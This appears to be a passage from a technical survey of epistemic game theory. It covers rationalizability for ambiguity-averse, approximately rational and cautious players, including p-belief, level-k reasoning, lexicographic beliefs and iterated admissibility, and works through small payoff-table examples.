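For Ann, a is worth $3v(L)$, b is worth $3v(R)$ and c is worth 1, so c is optimal if neither L nor R has a capacity above 1/3. This is possible if Ann is ambiguity-averse, because her capacity is then convex and $v(L)+v(R)\le 1$. If she is ambiguity-loving, $v(L)+v(R)\ge 1$, so a or b is worth at least 1.5, as for an expected-utility maximiser, and c is never optimal. Dominiak and Schipper prove that, in general, allowing players to be ambiguity-loving yields the same rationalizable strategies as ordinary probabilities. Allowing them to be ambiguity-averse may add strategies.

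They also redefine belief. A player believes an event if adding outcomes from outside it to any other event never changes that other event's capacity. A player who believes L must therefore have $v(R)=0$. Requiring only that L have a capacity of 1 would be too weak, because a player who likes ambiguity could give R a capacity of 1 as well and value both bets at 3. Conjunction holds again, although for infinite lists of events it needs a continuity condition on the capacity.

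To find the surviving strategies without calculating Choquet integrals, Dominiak and Schipper extend the game. Ann's opponent can now "choose" any non-empty set of strategies, and each of Ann's strategies gets its lowest payoff over the set:

| | {L} | {R} | {L, R} |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **b** | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **c** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A strategy is a best reply to some capacity exactly when no mixture of the player's original strategies strictly dominates it in the extended table. The coin toss between a and b now has expected payoffs of 1.5, 1.5 and 0, so it no longer dominates c. Repeatedly eliminating strategies that fail this test leaves the same strategies as Choquet rationality and common belief in Choquet rationality do in a universal type structure built from continuous capacities.

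A player who dislikes ambiguity need not perceive any, and the theory can fail if we require her to. When only one of her opponent's strategies survives, believing that he will choose a surviving strategy leaves no room for ambiguity. If we permit only non-additive capacities, she then has no permitted belief, and the procedure can delete every strategy.

#### Degrees of ambiguity aversion

In the smooth ambiguity model, a player assigns probabilities to several probabilistic models of her opponent's behaviour. She calculates a strategy's expected payoff under each model, applies an increasing function $\phi$ to each payoff, and averages the results using those probabilities. The more concave $\phi$ is, the more she dislikes not knowing which model is right. Suppose Ann assigns probability one half to a model in which Bob is certain to play L and one half to a model in which he is certain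 to play R. If $\phi(x)=\sqrt x$, each bet is worth about 0.87 and c is worth 1. If $\phi(x)=x$, the model reduces to expected utility and the bets are better than c. For $\phi(x)=x^r$ with $r\le 1$, some belief justifies c exactly when $3^r\le 2$, which means $r$ is at most about 0.63.

Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2016), in *A Note on Comparative Ambiguity Aversion and Justifiability*, prove that greater ambiguity aversion always expands the set of strategies that some belief justifies. They have a similar result for risk aversion. Their 2014 working paper of the same title points out that greater ambiguity aversion therefore also expands the set of rationalizable strategies in a game. It can thus make a player harder to predict for an observer who knows her attitude to ambiguity but not her beliefs. A strongly averse Ann still bets on L if she is sure of L, but she may also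 play it safe if she isn't.

### Players who accept small losses

A player may also settle for a strategy that is nearly optimal. Let $s_i$ be acceptable under $\mu$ if no other strategy has an expected payoff more than $\varepsilon$ higher. Strategy c comes closest to being optimal when Ann thinks L and R are equally likely, and its expected payoff is then 0.5 below the best available. If $\varepsilon \geq 0.5$, c is acceptable under that belief and every strategy in the game survives.

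By the minimax argument behind the dominance lemma, some belief makes a strategy acceptable exactly when $v\le\varepsilon$, where $v$ is the largest advantage over the strategy that any mixture guarantees. The linear programme for strict dominance already calculates $v$, which is therefore the smallest tolerance at which the strategy is acceptable under some belief. For c, the coin toss between a and b guarantees the largest advantage, 0.5.

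The rationality event contains the strategy-type pairs in which the strategy's expected payoff is within $\varepsilon$ of the best reply's under the type's belief, and the general theorem applies. In a finite game, only finitely many values of $v$ can arise during deletion. If $\varepsilon$ is smaller than all the positive values, the procedure deletes the same strategies as before. Ordinary rationalizability is therefore robust to sufficiently small mistakes, though how small they must be depends on the game.

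### Belief with probability less than one

RCBR requires Ann to be certain that Bob is rational. We can relax this by requiring only $p$-belief, where Ann $p$-believes an event if she gives it a probability of at least $p$. Dov Monderer and Dov Samet used this idea in 1989 to approximate common knowledge.

Conjunction fails for $p$-belief, so the two definitions of RCBR that agreed for certainty now differ. Under the definition that lists each order of belief separately, the guaranteed probability that the orders hold together falls as more orders are included, and Ann may assign probability zero to all of them holding at once.

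The recursive definition avoids the problem because it requires $p$-belief in the joint event at each level:

$$R_i^{1}=R_i,\qquad R_i^{m+1}=R_i^{m}\cap\{(s_i,t_i):\beta_i(t_i)(R_{-i}^{m})\ge p\}.$$

Each of these events contains the next. The probability of their intersection is therefore the limit of their probabilities, which is still at least $p$. A player who satisfies every level thus gives a probability of at least $p$ to the others doing so as well, and the earlier proof works with this procedure:

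$$S_i^{p,0}=S_i,\qquad S_i^{p,m+1}=\{s_i:s_i\text{ is a best reply to some }\mu\text{ with }\mu(S_{-i}^{p,m})\ge p\}.$$

*On p-rationalizability and approximate common certainty of rationality* (Hu, 2007) proves that common $p$-belief in rationality implies $p$-rationalizability in games with compact strategy sets, and uses the concept to study how robust rationalizable sets are.

In Ann and Bob's game, c is never a best reply, so the first round deletes it for every $p$. But Bob may still give c a probability of up to $1-p$, and R is a best reply if c has a probability of at least 0.1. If $p$ is 0.9 or less, R and b both survive, which leaves four profiles. If $p$ is greater than 0.9, the second round deletes R. Ann then gives R a probability below 0.1, so b is no longer a best reply, and only (a, L) survives. A 10 per cent doubt about Ann's rationality is enough to prevent two of the three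 deletions, because R gives Bob such a high payoff if she plays c by mistake.

As $p$ approaches one, every finite game behaves like this one. Suppose ordinary deletion removes a strategy because some mixture beats it by at least $v$ against all the profiles that are left. Against other profiles, the mixture may do worse by up to $D$. Under a belief that gives the remaining profiles a probability of at least $p$, the mixture is still ahead by at least

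$$pv-(1-p)D,$$

which is positive if $p>D/(v+D)$. For Bob's R, $v=1$ and $D=9$, so the threshold is 0.9. A finite game has finitely many deletions, so there is a largest threshold, and it is below one. Above it, $p$-rationalizability and ordinary rationalizability coincide exactly.

*Weak Dominance and Approximate Common Knowledge* (Börgers, 1994) proves that if players must also give every profile positive probability, the limit changes to one round of deleting weakly dominated strategies followed by the usual deletion. For players with a common prior, *Approximate knowledge of rationality and correlated equilibria* replaces Aumann's assumption of common knowledge of rationality with $p$-belief and shows that the resulting set of outcomes varies continuously with $p$.

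### Finitely many orders of belief

People may be certain that others are rational without continuing the reasoning very far. Rationality and $m$ orders of belief in rationality allow exactly the strategies that survive $m+1$ rounds of elimination, provided that the type structure is rich enough. Players can also reach rationalizable choices without higher orders of belief in rationality. They need to know something about one another's behaviour, but they need not know the reasons for it. Zambrano considers a set of states in which everyone is rational and knows that play stays within $Z$, the set of profiles that players choose in those states. Each choice is then a best reply to a belief over $Z$, so all of them are rationalizable.

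Most experiments on strategic reasoning use a different model. Level-k analysis starts from an assumed distribution of play, called the anchor. A level-1 player chooses a best reply to the anchor, a level-2 player chooses a best reply to some belief about level-1 players, and so on. Suppose the anchor makes all of a player's strategies equally likely. At level 1, Bob gives c a probability of one third and plays R. The rest follows from this:

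| | Level-k choices: Ann | Level-k choices: Bob | Survive $k$ rounds: Ann | Survive $k$ rounds: Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **$k=1$** | a, b | R | a, b | L, R |
| **$k=2$** | b | L | a, b | L |
| **$k\ge 3$** | a | L | a | L |

A level-k choice always survives $k$ rounds of deletion, but some choices that survive $k$ rounds are not level-k choices. *Two Approaches to Iterated Reasoning in Games* (Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Kneeland, 2020) illustrates this with an undercutting game. Two players each name a whole number from 1 to, say, 10. A player gets a payoff of 1 if her number is exactly one below the other's, or if both name 1, and 0 otherwise. Rationality excludes only 10, and each further order of belief in rationality excludes the next highest number. But if the anchor is certainty that the other player will name 5, a level-1 player names 4, a level-2 player names 3, and nobody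 at any level names more than 4.

The two approaches can give different results even when the anchor is built into the players' beliefs. Brandenburger and colleagues construct type structures in which some types, the 1-types, have the anchor as their belief about play. The 2-types are certain that the others are 1-types, the 3-types are certain that the others are 2-types, and so on. Apart from this, the structures contain every possible belief. Over the whole of such a structure, rationality and $m-1$ orders of belief in rationality still allow every strategy that survives $m$ rounds, whatever the anchor.

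A 2-type is certain of what the others expect, but not of what they will do. If the anchor makes L and R equally likely, Bob's 2-types are certain that Ann considers them equally likely, which would make it irrational for her to play c. But the definition of a 2-type still allows Bob to expect c. We get level-k choices only if we also vary the epistemic condition with the type, by requiring 1-types to be rational, 2-types to be rational and believe in rationality, and so on. Brandenburger and colleagues regard this as a real difference between the approaches, partly because a researcher who could fit conditions to types in this way might be able to justify any solution concept. The assignment of conditions to types isn't unique either, since in these structures one type can be both a 1-type and a 3-type.

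An experimenter therefore can't simply infer orders of belief in rationality from estimated levels. If Bob plays R, he may be rational, but he isn't certain that Ann is. If he plays L, his choice is consistent with any number of orders. Yet he must be at level 2 or higher if the anchor is uniform, and he could be at level 1 if the anchor assigns probability 1 to a.

This problem affects two of the most popular games in the level-k literature, the beauty contest and the 11–20 game. In the 11–20 game, each player asks for an amount from 11 to 20 and receives it, plus a bonus if she asks for exactly one less than the other player. With an anchor of 20, a level-1 player asks for 19, a level-2 player for 18, and so on down to 11. But in a version that Brandenburger and colleagues discuss, every amount is rationalizable, so a request for 17 looks like level 3 but is also compatible with RCBR.

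An experimenter can tell the orders apart only with games in which they lead to different choices. Terri Kneeland's 2015 experiment used ring games, in which each player's payoff depends only on her own choice and one neighbour's. Suppose that Ann's payoff depends on Bob's choice and Bob's on Carol's, and that Ann's and Bob's best replies change with their neighbour's choice. Carol has one strategy that is best whatever anyone else does. If only Carol's payoffs change, so that a different strategy becomes best for her, she should switch if she is rational. Bob should switch if he is rational and believes that Carol is. Ann should switch if she is rational, believes that Bob is, and believes that he believes Carol is.

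A player who fails to switch therefore lacks at least one of the required orders. To infer that a player who does switch has all of them, we must also assume that people who don't reason as far as Carol's payoffs ignore changes in them. The epistemic conditions alone don't imply this, because Bob could doubt that Carol is rational and still expect her to change her choice for some other reason.

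## Requiring players to be cautious

The general theorem in the previous section covers any criterion for when a strategy is acceptable under a belief, but its answer can be useless for one natural criterion, which requires a player to be cautious as well as maximise her expected payoff. A cautious player gives every profile of the others' strategies a positive probability, however small. In some games, no player can meet this criterion and also commonly believe that everyone meets it.

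The problem already arises in a game with two strategies each, where Ann picks the row and Bob the column:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 2, 1 | 0, 1 |
| **D** | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |

All four profiles are correlated rationalizable. U is Ann's best reply to L, and D is her best reply to R. L always gives Bob a payoff of 1, the most he can get. R is also a best reply if he is certain that Ann will play U, but it has a lower expected payoff than L if he thinks she might play D. A cautious Bob therefore plays L, and Ann plays U if she expects this, so caution seems to leave only (U, L).

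### Weak dominance

A strategy $s_i$ is weakly dominated if there is a pure or mixed strategy $\sigma_i$ with

$$u_i(\sigma_i,s_{-i})\ge u_i(s_i,s_{-i})\quad\text{for every } s_{-i}\in S_{-i},$$

and with a strict inequality for at least one $s_{-i}$. Otherwise it is admissible. In the game above, L weakly dominates R.

A strategy is admissible exactly when it is a best reply to some full-support belief, which gives every profile in $S_{-i}$ positive probability. If $\sigma_i$ weakly dominates $s_i$, then $\sigma_i$ has a higher expected payoff than $s_i$ under any such belief, so $s_i$ is not a best reply.

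For the converse, let $s_i^*$ be admissible, and let $d(\sigma_i,s_{-i})$ be the advantage of $\sigma_i$ over $s_i^*$ against $s_{-i}$. Among the mixtures that never do worse than $s_i^*$, look for the one with the largest total advantage, $\sum_{s_{-i}}d(\sigma_i,s_{-i})$. This maximum is zero, since a positive total would mean that $s_i^*$ is weakly dominated. The duality theorem of linear programming then provides numbers $\lambda(s_{-i})\ge 0$ such that

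$$\sum_{s_{-i}}\bigl(1+\lambda(s_{-i})\bigr)\,d(\sigma_i,s_{-i})\le 0\quad\text{for every }\sigma_i.$$

The weights $1+\lambda(s_{-i})$ are all positive. Dividing them by their sum gives a full-support belief to which $s_i^*$ is a best reply. With three or more players, this belief may have to be correlated.

In *Admissibility in Games*, Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Keisler (2008) find admissibility reasonable because it captures the idea that a player takes all of the others' strategies into account. They add that it gives sharp predictions in many games of applied interest.

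### Why caution conflicts with certainty

Bob's only reason to avoid R is the chance that Ann plays D. But if he is certain that she is rational and expects L, he must also be certain that she will play U, which makes L and R equally good for him. The argument that leads Ann to expect L therefore removes Bob's reason to choose L over R.

To require caution, let the rationality event $R_i$ contain the strategy-type pairs in which the type's belief about play has full support and the strategy is a best reply to it. All of Bob's pairs in this event use L. If Ann is certain that Bob is rational, she gives R probability zero, so she isn't cautious and can't be rational herself. Her second-level event, $R_a^2$, is therefore empty. Bob can't believe an empty event, so his third-level event is empty too.

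The same thing happens in every game where caution rules out some strategy. Brandenburger and colleagues credit Samuelson with pointing out the problem in 1992. To avoid it, we have to change what rationality requires, what it means to believe an event, or how we represent a belief.

### Players who are almost certain

The simplest change is to let Ann be slightly unsure that Bob is rational. Rationality still includes full support, but each level of the recursion requires only $p$-belief, for some $p$ below one, in the joint event at the previous level. In the game above, Bob still plays only L. Ann must give L probability at least $p$, and D is a best reply only if she gives L probability at most one half, so only (U, L) remains for any $p$ between one half and one.

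Börgers showed that, in general, if $p$ is high enough, the remaining strategies are those that survive one round of deleting weakly dominated strategies, followed by the usual deletion of strictly dominated strategies. Eddie Dekel and Drew Fudenberg introduced this procedure in 1990. According to Dekel and Siniscalchi, the aim was to find a solution concept that is robust to small changes in payoffs, and the characterisation by almost-common belief came later.

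The following game shows why the procedure deletes weakly dominated strategies only once. Ann can stay out or enter. If she stays out, both players get 2. If she enters, she and Bob each get something only if they both choose A or both choose B. *Cautious Belief and Iterated Admissibility*, by Emiliano Catonini and Nicodemo De Vito, presents this game with different labels.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
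| **Out** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **In-A** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **In-B** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Out strictly dominates In-B, so the first round deletes In-B. After that, A weakly dominates B for Bob, because A and B do equally well against Out and A does better against In-A. But A doesn't strictly dominate B, so the Dekel–Fudenberg procedure stops and leaves four profiles.

Iterated admissibility, by contrast, deletes all weakly dominated strategies in every round. It deletes B next. It then deletes Out, because In-A gives Ann a payoff of 3 against A, so only (In-A, A) is left.

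Almost-common belief allows B because it doesn't restrict how Bob divides his remaining doubt between In-A and In-B. Suppose he is nearly certain that Ann will stay out. B is then a best reply if he thinks In-B is at least a third as likely as In-A. He may think this even though In-B is never rational for Ann and In-A may well be rational. To justify iterated admissibility, we need a reason for Bob to take In-A more seriously than In-B.

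How close $p$ must be to one depends on the game. Dekel and Siniscalchi find this unappealing because it tailors the assumptions to the game. They also describe a variant, based on work by Schuhmacher, that weakens rationality instead of belief. Players can randomise, and each must have full-support expectations and play each pure strategy that isn't a best reply with probability at most $\varepsilon$. Common belief in this, held with certainty, leads to the same procedure if we count only strategies played with probability above $\varepsilon$. But how small $\varepsilon$ must be again depends on the game.

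### Breaking ties by considering other strategies

*Admissibility and Event-Rationality* (Barelli and Galanis, 2010) keeps ordinary type structures and certainty and changes only the definition of rationality. Under their definition, a player may rule out some of her opponent's strategies but must still consider them when her beliefs leave her indifferent between two of her own.

A strategy $s_i$ is event-rational for a belief $\mu$ and a tie-breaking set $E$ of the opponent's strategies if it meets two conditions:

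- It is a best reply to $\mu$.
- Suppose some mixed strategy $\sigma_i$ has the same payoff as $s_i$ against every strategy with positive probability under $\mu$. If $E$ contains other strategies, then some belief that gives positive probability to exactly those other strategies must make $s_i$ at least as good as $\sigma_i$.

If $E$ contains all the opponent's strategies, a strategy is event-rational for some belief exactly when it is admissible. In the game with U and D, suppose Bob is certain that Ann plays U. L and R then give him the same payoff, so he breaks the tie by considering D, against which L is better. If Ann is certain that Bob plays L, U is better for her than D, so she has no tie to break. Each player can therefore be certain that the other is event-rational, certain that the other is certain of this, and so on.

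Barelli and Galanis prove that event-rationality and common belief in it lead to the Dekel–Fudenberg procedure when the type structure is complete, and that both conditions can hold if the structure is also compact and continuous. When Ann can stay out, Bob may be certain that she will and still play B, because he can break the tie in favour of B by thinking mainly of In-B.

Iterated admissibility follows from a stricter condition. At each level, a player must also believe that her own choice is event-rational when she breaks ties using only the opponent's strategies that have survived so far. After the first level, In-B is no longer in Bob's tie-breaking set, so he must compare A and B against In-A, against which A does better, and Ann then enters.

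The approach avoids the conflict by separating the strategies a player considers possible from those she uses to break ties. However, the stricter condition nearly assumes its conclusion, because its criterion for each round refers to the strategies that survived the previous round. It also requires players to have beliefs about their own strategies, which Dekel and Siniscalchi prefer to leave out of type structures.

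### Ranked hypotheses

A third approach represents a player's beliefs by a lexicographic probability system, which is a finite list of probability distributions $(\mu_0,\mu_1,\dots,\mu_{n-1})$, instead of a single distribution. The player first compares strategies by their expected payoffs under $\mu_0$, her primary hypothesis. If some tie, she compares those under $\mu_1$, and so on. She doesn't rule out an event that has positive probability only under a later hypothesis, but she considers it infinitely less likely than any event that has positive probability under an earlier one.

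Suppose that in the game with U and D, Ann's primary hypothesis is L and her secondary one is R, while Bob's are U and D:

| Strategy | Payoff under primary hypothesis | Payoff under secondary hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: U** | 2 | 0 |
| **Ann: D** | 1 | 1 |
| **Bob: L** | 1 | 1 |
| **Bob: R** | 1 | 0 |

Ann chooses U because it is better under her primary hypothesis. Bob is indifferent between L and R under his primary hypothesis, so he chooses L because it is better under his secondary one. Both are cautious, yet each considers the other's rational strategy infinitely more likely than the irrational one.

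In the weakest sense, Ann believes that Bob is rational if her primary hypothesis gives his rationality probability one. According to Brandenburger and colleagues, Brandenburger used this notion in 1992 and obtained the Dekel–Fudenberg procedure. They knew of no corresponding result for complete structures, but Catonini and De Vito later proved one for the structure that contains all lexicographic belief hierarchies. This notion doesn't require a threshold $p$ that fits the game. But Bob can still play B when Ann can stay out, because only his primary hypothesis has to give her rationality probability one. He can have Out as his primary hypothesis, In-B as his secondary one and In-A last.

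Brandenburger and colleagues use a stronger notion, which they call assumption. A player assumes an event $E$ if there is a level $j$ such that

$$\mu_k(E)=1\ \text{ for }k\le j,\qquad \mu_k(E)=0\ \text{ for }k>j,$$

and every part of $E$ has positive probability under some hypothesis. In a finite type structure, the parts are the individual strategy-type pairs in $E$. In an infinite one, where single pairs may all have probability zero, they are the non-empty intersections of $E$ with open sets. The player therefore works through everything in $E$ before she considers anything outside it.

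A strategy-type pair is in the rationality event if the type's hypotheses together have full support over both strategies and types and the strategy is lexicographically optimal. As before, a pair reaches level $m+1$ if it is in $R_i^m$ and the type assumes $R_{-i}^m$. A pair that reaches every level satisfies rationality and common assumption of rationality (RCAR).

If Bob assumes that Ann is rational, and some type of hers could rationally play In-A, he must consider In-A before In-B, so he plays A. A structure is complete here if it contains every full-support lexicographic belief and at least one belief without full support. In a complete structure, rationality and $m$ orders of assumption allow exactly the strategies that survive $m+1$ rounds of iterated admissibility.

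### Why players must allow for incautious opponents

A complete structure needs some types without full support because Ann may have to consider the possibility that Bob isn't cautious. Dekel and Siniscalchi explain this with a game in which Ann has the following payoffs:

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **U** | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| **M** | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| **D** | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Whatever Ann does, Bob gets 0 from L and 1 from C or R, so L is strictly dominated. Iterated admissibility deletes only L, so D should be consistent with RCAR.

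While Ann gives L probability zero, D is optimal only if C and R are equally likely, and then all three of her strategies have an expected payoff of 2. A later hypothesis that gives L positive probability must break the tie, and U does better than D under it unless R also has positive probability. But every cautious type of Bob's can rationally play R. If Ann assumes that Bob is rational, she can't return to rational strategy-type pairs once she has considered irrational ones. The R in her later hypothesis must therefore be played by a type of Bob's that isn't cautious.

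Brandenburger and colleagues think this is appropriate because if Ann considers everything possible, she should also consider it possible that Bob doesn't. But it means that under assumption, caution can't always be common certainty, even though the theory requires every rational player to be cautious.

### When common assumption is impossible

A finite game needs only finitely many rounds of elimination, so finitely many orders of assumption are always enough to reach the iteratively admissible strategies. Brandenburger and colleagues wanted one condition that worked for all games, and RCAR was the natural candidate. However, they proved that no state in a complete and continuous structure satisfies RCAR if at least one player's payoff depends on her own choice.

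The reason is that a lexicographic belief has only finitely many hypotheses. Two events that a player assumes at the same level must have the same closure, which is the set together with all its limit points. In a complete and continuous structure, the closures of $R_b^1,R_b^2,\dots$ are all different, because at every order Bob has many types that meet that order's condition but not the next. Ann must therefore assume the first $m$ of these events at $m$ different levels, which takes at least $m$ hypotheses, so no type can assume them all.

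Brandenburger and colleagues suspected that even infinite lists wouldn't help, because a player who assumes smaller and smaller events must eventually reach her primary hypothesis. They also required different hypotheses to concentrate on separate events, but *Lexicographic Beliefs and Assumption* (Dekel et al., 2016) extended the analysis to lists without this requirement, and the impossibility remains.

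In ordinary type structures, the counterexample for complete structures relied on missing hierarchies, so it does not apply to the universal structure. Here, RCAR is impossible even in the universal structure, which contains every lexicographic hierarchy, because that structure is complete and continuous.

*Common Assumption of Rationality* (Keisler and Lee, 2023) answered a question left open in 2008. For every non-trivial finite game with two players, it constructs a complete but discontinuous structure in which RCAR is possible. It also proves that whenever RCAR is possible in a complete structure, it yields exactly the iteratively admissible strategies. A type that satisfies RCAR has finitely many hypotheses, so it must assume all the events $R_b^m$ from some order on at a single level. It also assumes their intersection at that level, and all these sets have the same closure. Because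 Bob has only finitely many strategies, sets with the same closure contain the same strategies, so the intersection contains exactly the strategies that survive every round.

Keisler and Lee show that having too many hierarchies can't fully explain why continuous structures rule out RCAR. They start with a complete structure in which RCAR is possible, then make the belief maps continuous by declaring more sets of types open, without changing the types' beliefs or which sets count as events. The hierarchies stay the same, but RCAR becomes impossible. With more open sets, an event has more parts, and a player must give positive probability to each of them to assume the event. Keisler and Lee therefore interpret the open sets as the degree of caution that assumption requires.

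Here the choice of open sets directly affects the meaning of "assumes", whereas in the standard theorem it matters only because it affects which sets count as events. RCAR can therefore be possible in one structure but not in another with the same hierarchies. This is awkward for Dekel and Siniscalchi's approach, which permits only assumptions that can be stated in terms of the players' hierarchies. Keisler and Lee's structure also depends on the game, and it is an open question whether one structure could work for all games with the same strategies.

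### Caution about strategies only

A player's payoff depends on her opponent's strategy but not on his type, so it isn't obvious why she must be cautious about types. *A Conceptually Well-Founded Characterization of Iterated Admissibility* (2019) objects that full support in a complete structure requires players to give positive probability to every strategy and also to every belief that others could have about beliefs.

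Catonini and De Vito require full support only over strategies. They also replace assumption with cautious belief. A player cautiously believes $E$ if there is a level $j$ such that

- $\mu_k(E)=1$ for every $k\le j$, and
- for every opponents' profile that occurs in $E$, some hypothesis up to level $j$ gives positive probability to pairs in $E$ with that profile.

Before Ann considers that Bob may be irrational, she must consider every strategy he could rationally play, but not every type he could play it with. The definition also does not restrict hypotheses after level $j$, so she may return to rational pairs later. In the 3 by 3 game, she can therefore justify D even if all of Bob's types are cautious. Her primary hypothesis makes C and R equally likely, and her secondary one makes L and R equally likely. Under the secondary hypothesis, D is worth 2.5, while U and M are each worth 2.

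*Cautious Belief and Iterated Admissibility* proves that cautious rationality and common cautious belief in it yield exactly the iteratively admissible strategies in every structure that contains the hierarchies of all finite lexicographic structures. The universal structure is one of these, so players can meet both conditions there, and a single structure works for every game with the same strategies. As with ordinary beliefs, completeness alone does not guarantee the result. The theorem still holds if there is common certainty of caution.

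The proof builds a finite structure whose levels match the rounds of iterated admissibility, then finds the same types inside the larger structure. The larger structure contains additional rational pairs, so its events are bigger than the finite one's. Ordinary belief in an event carries over to any larger event, but cautious belief carries over only if the larger event contains no new strategies. Here it contains none, because the strategies at every level are the same in both structures.

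### Why the choice of type structure matters more

Neither assumption nor cautious belief is monotonic. Suppose Bob has three strategies. Ann's primary hypothesis is that he will play the first, and her secondary hypothesis is that the other two are equally likely. She assumes that he will play the first, but she doesn't assume that he will play the first or the second, because she considers the second no more likely than the third.

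This failure affects the definition of common assumption. A player could assume the joint event that Bob is rational and assumes that she is rational, without assuming the larger event that Bob is rational. Brandenburger and colleagues therefore require each level of assumption to hold separately.

It also changes the role of the type structure. In the game where Ann can stay out, give each player one type with the following hypotheses, in order:

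| Type | Primary | Secondary | Tertiary |
|---|---|---|---|
| $t_a$ | $(B,t_b)$ | $(A,t_b)$ | |
| $t_b$ | $(\text{Out},t_a)$ | $(\text{In-B},t_a)$ | $(\text{In-A},t_a)$ |

Ann stays out because she expects B. Bob's two strategies do equally well against Out, and his secondary hypothesis favours B. He can rank In-B ahead of In-A because both are irrational for Ann's only type. Each player cautiously believes that the other is rational, and the same holds at every higher level of belief. The structure therefore yields (Out, B), which shares no strategy with the iteratively admissible profile, (In-A, A).

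Now add a type $u_a$ of Ann's with primary hypothesis $(A,t_b)$ and secondary hypothesis $(B,t_b)$. This type rationally plays In-A. Bob's beliefs are unchanged, but he no longer cautiously believes that Ann is rational, because he never considers $u_a$ playing In-A. No state satisfies the conditions any more. Adding further types for both players can make the conditions possible again, and once the structure contains all finite hierarchies, the conditions leave only (In-A, A).

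In an ordinary type structure, adding types never removes a strategy, because whether a strategy-type pair satisfies RCBR depends only on the strategy and the type's own hierarchy. With assumption or cautious belief, whether a pair meets the conditions also depends on which hierarchies the other players' types have in the structure, so a richer structure may allow different strategies, or fewer. The union of the strategies allowed across all structures, which is $S^\infty$ for RCBR, may therefore include strategies that iterated admissibility excludes.

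Brandenburger and colleagues use self-admissible sets to describe what can happen across all structures. A product set $Q$ is self-admissible if each strategy in $Q_i$ is admissible both in the whole game and when player $i$'s opponents are restricted to $Q_{-i}$. $Q_i$ must also contain every strategy in any mixture that gives player $i$ the same payoffs as a strategy in $Q_i$. Both RCAR and its counterpart with cautious belief yield a self-admissible set in every structure, and each such set arises in some structure. In the game where Ann can stay out, the non-empty self-admissible sets are $\{\text{Out}\}\times\{B\}$, $\{\text{Out}\}\times\{A,B\}$ and $\{\text{In-A}\}\times\{A\}$.

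Brandenburger and colleagues interpret a small structure as the context of the game, such as the players' shared history. On this reading, (Out, B) is reasonable if that history makes it inconceivable that Ann would expect A. An analyst who wants iterated admissibility must assume that the players have no such context. The Dekel–Fudenberg procedure requires weaker assumptions because it can use a monotonic notion of belief. The strategies that survive it always include those from small structures, but its prediction is weaker.

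Caution doesn't lead to a single solution concept, even in a universal structure. *Comprehensive Rationalizability* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2019) proposes another version of common cautious belief in rationality. The resulting concept refines ordinary rationalizability and coincides with iterated admissibility in many economic applications. In general, though, each can allow strategies that the other excludes.

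### Cautious players in sequential games

In the game where Ann can stay out, cautious belief makes Bob consider In-A before In-B, although he may never have to act on the difference. If he chooses only after learning that Ann has entered, he can reason more directly. Ann has given up a payoff of 2, and entering to play B could give her at most 1, so if she is rational, she must intend to play A.

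*Prudent Rationalizability and the Best Rationalization Principle* (De Vito, 2025) extends cautious belief to games with an explicit order of moves. Players' probabilities can include infinitesimals, which are positive but smaller than every positive real number, so a player can consider one strategy infinitely more likely than another without ruling either out. A player must cautiously believe an event at the start and keep cautiously believing it as long as what she has seen is consistent with it.

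De Vito uses this to redefine prudent rationalizability, which Heifetz and co-authors defined in 2021 by deleting strategies. The new definition instead restricts the players' beliefs round by round. He proves that the two definitions agree and yield the iteratively admissible strategies. The paper doesn't derive prudent rationalizability from an event in a type structure. A suitable structure for these hierarchies is the subject of a paper in progress, and De Vito expects the result for cautious belief to be the natural starting point.
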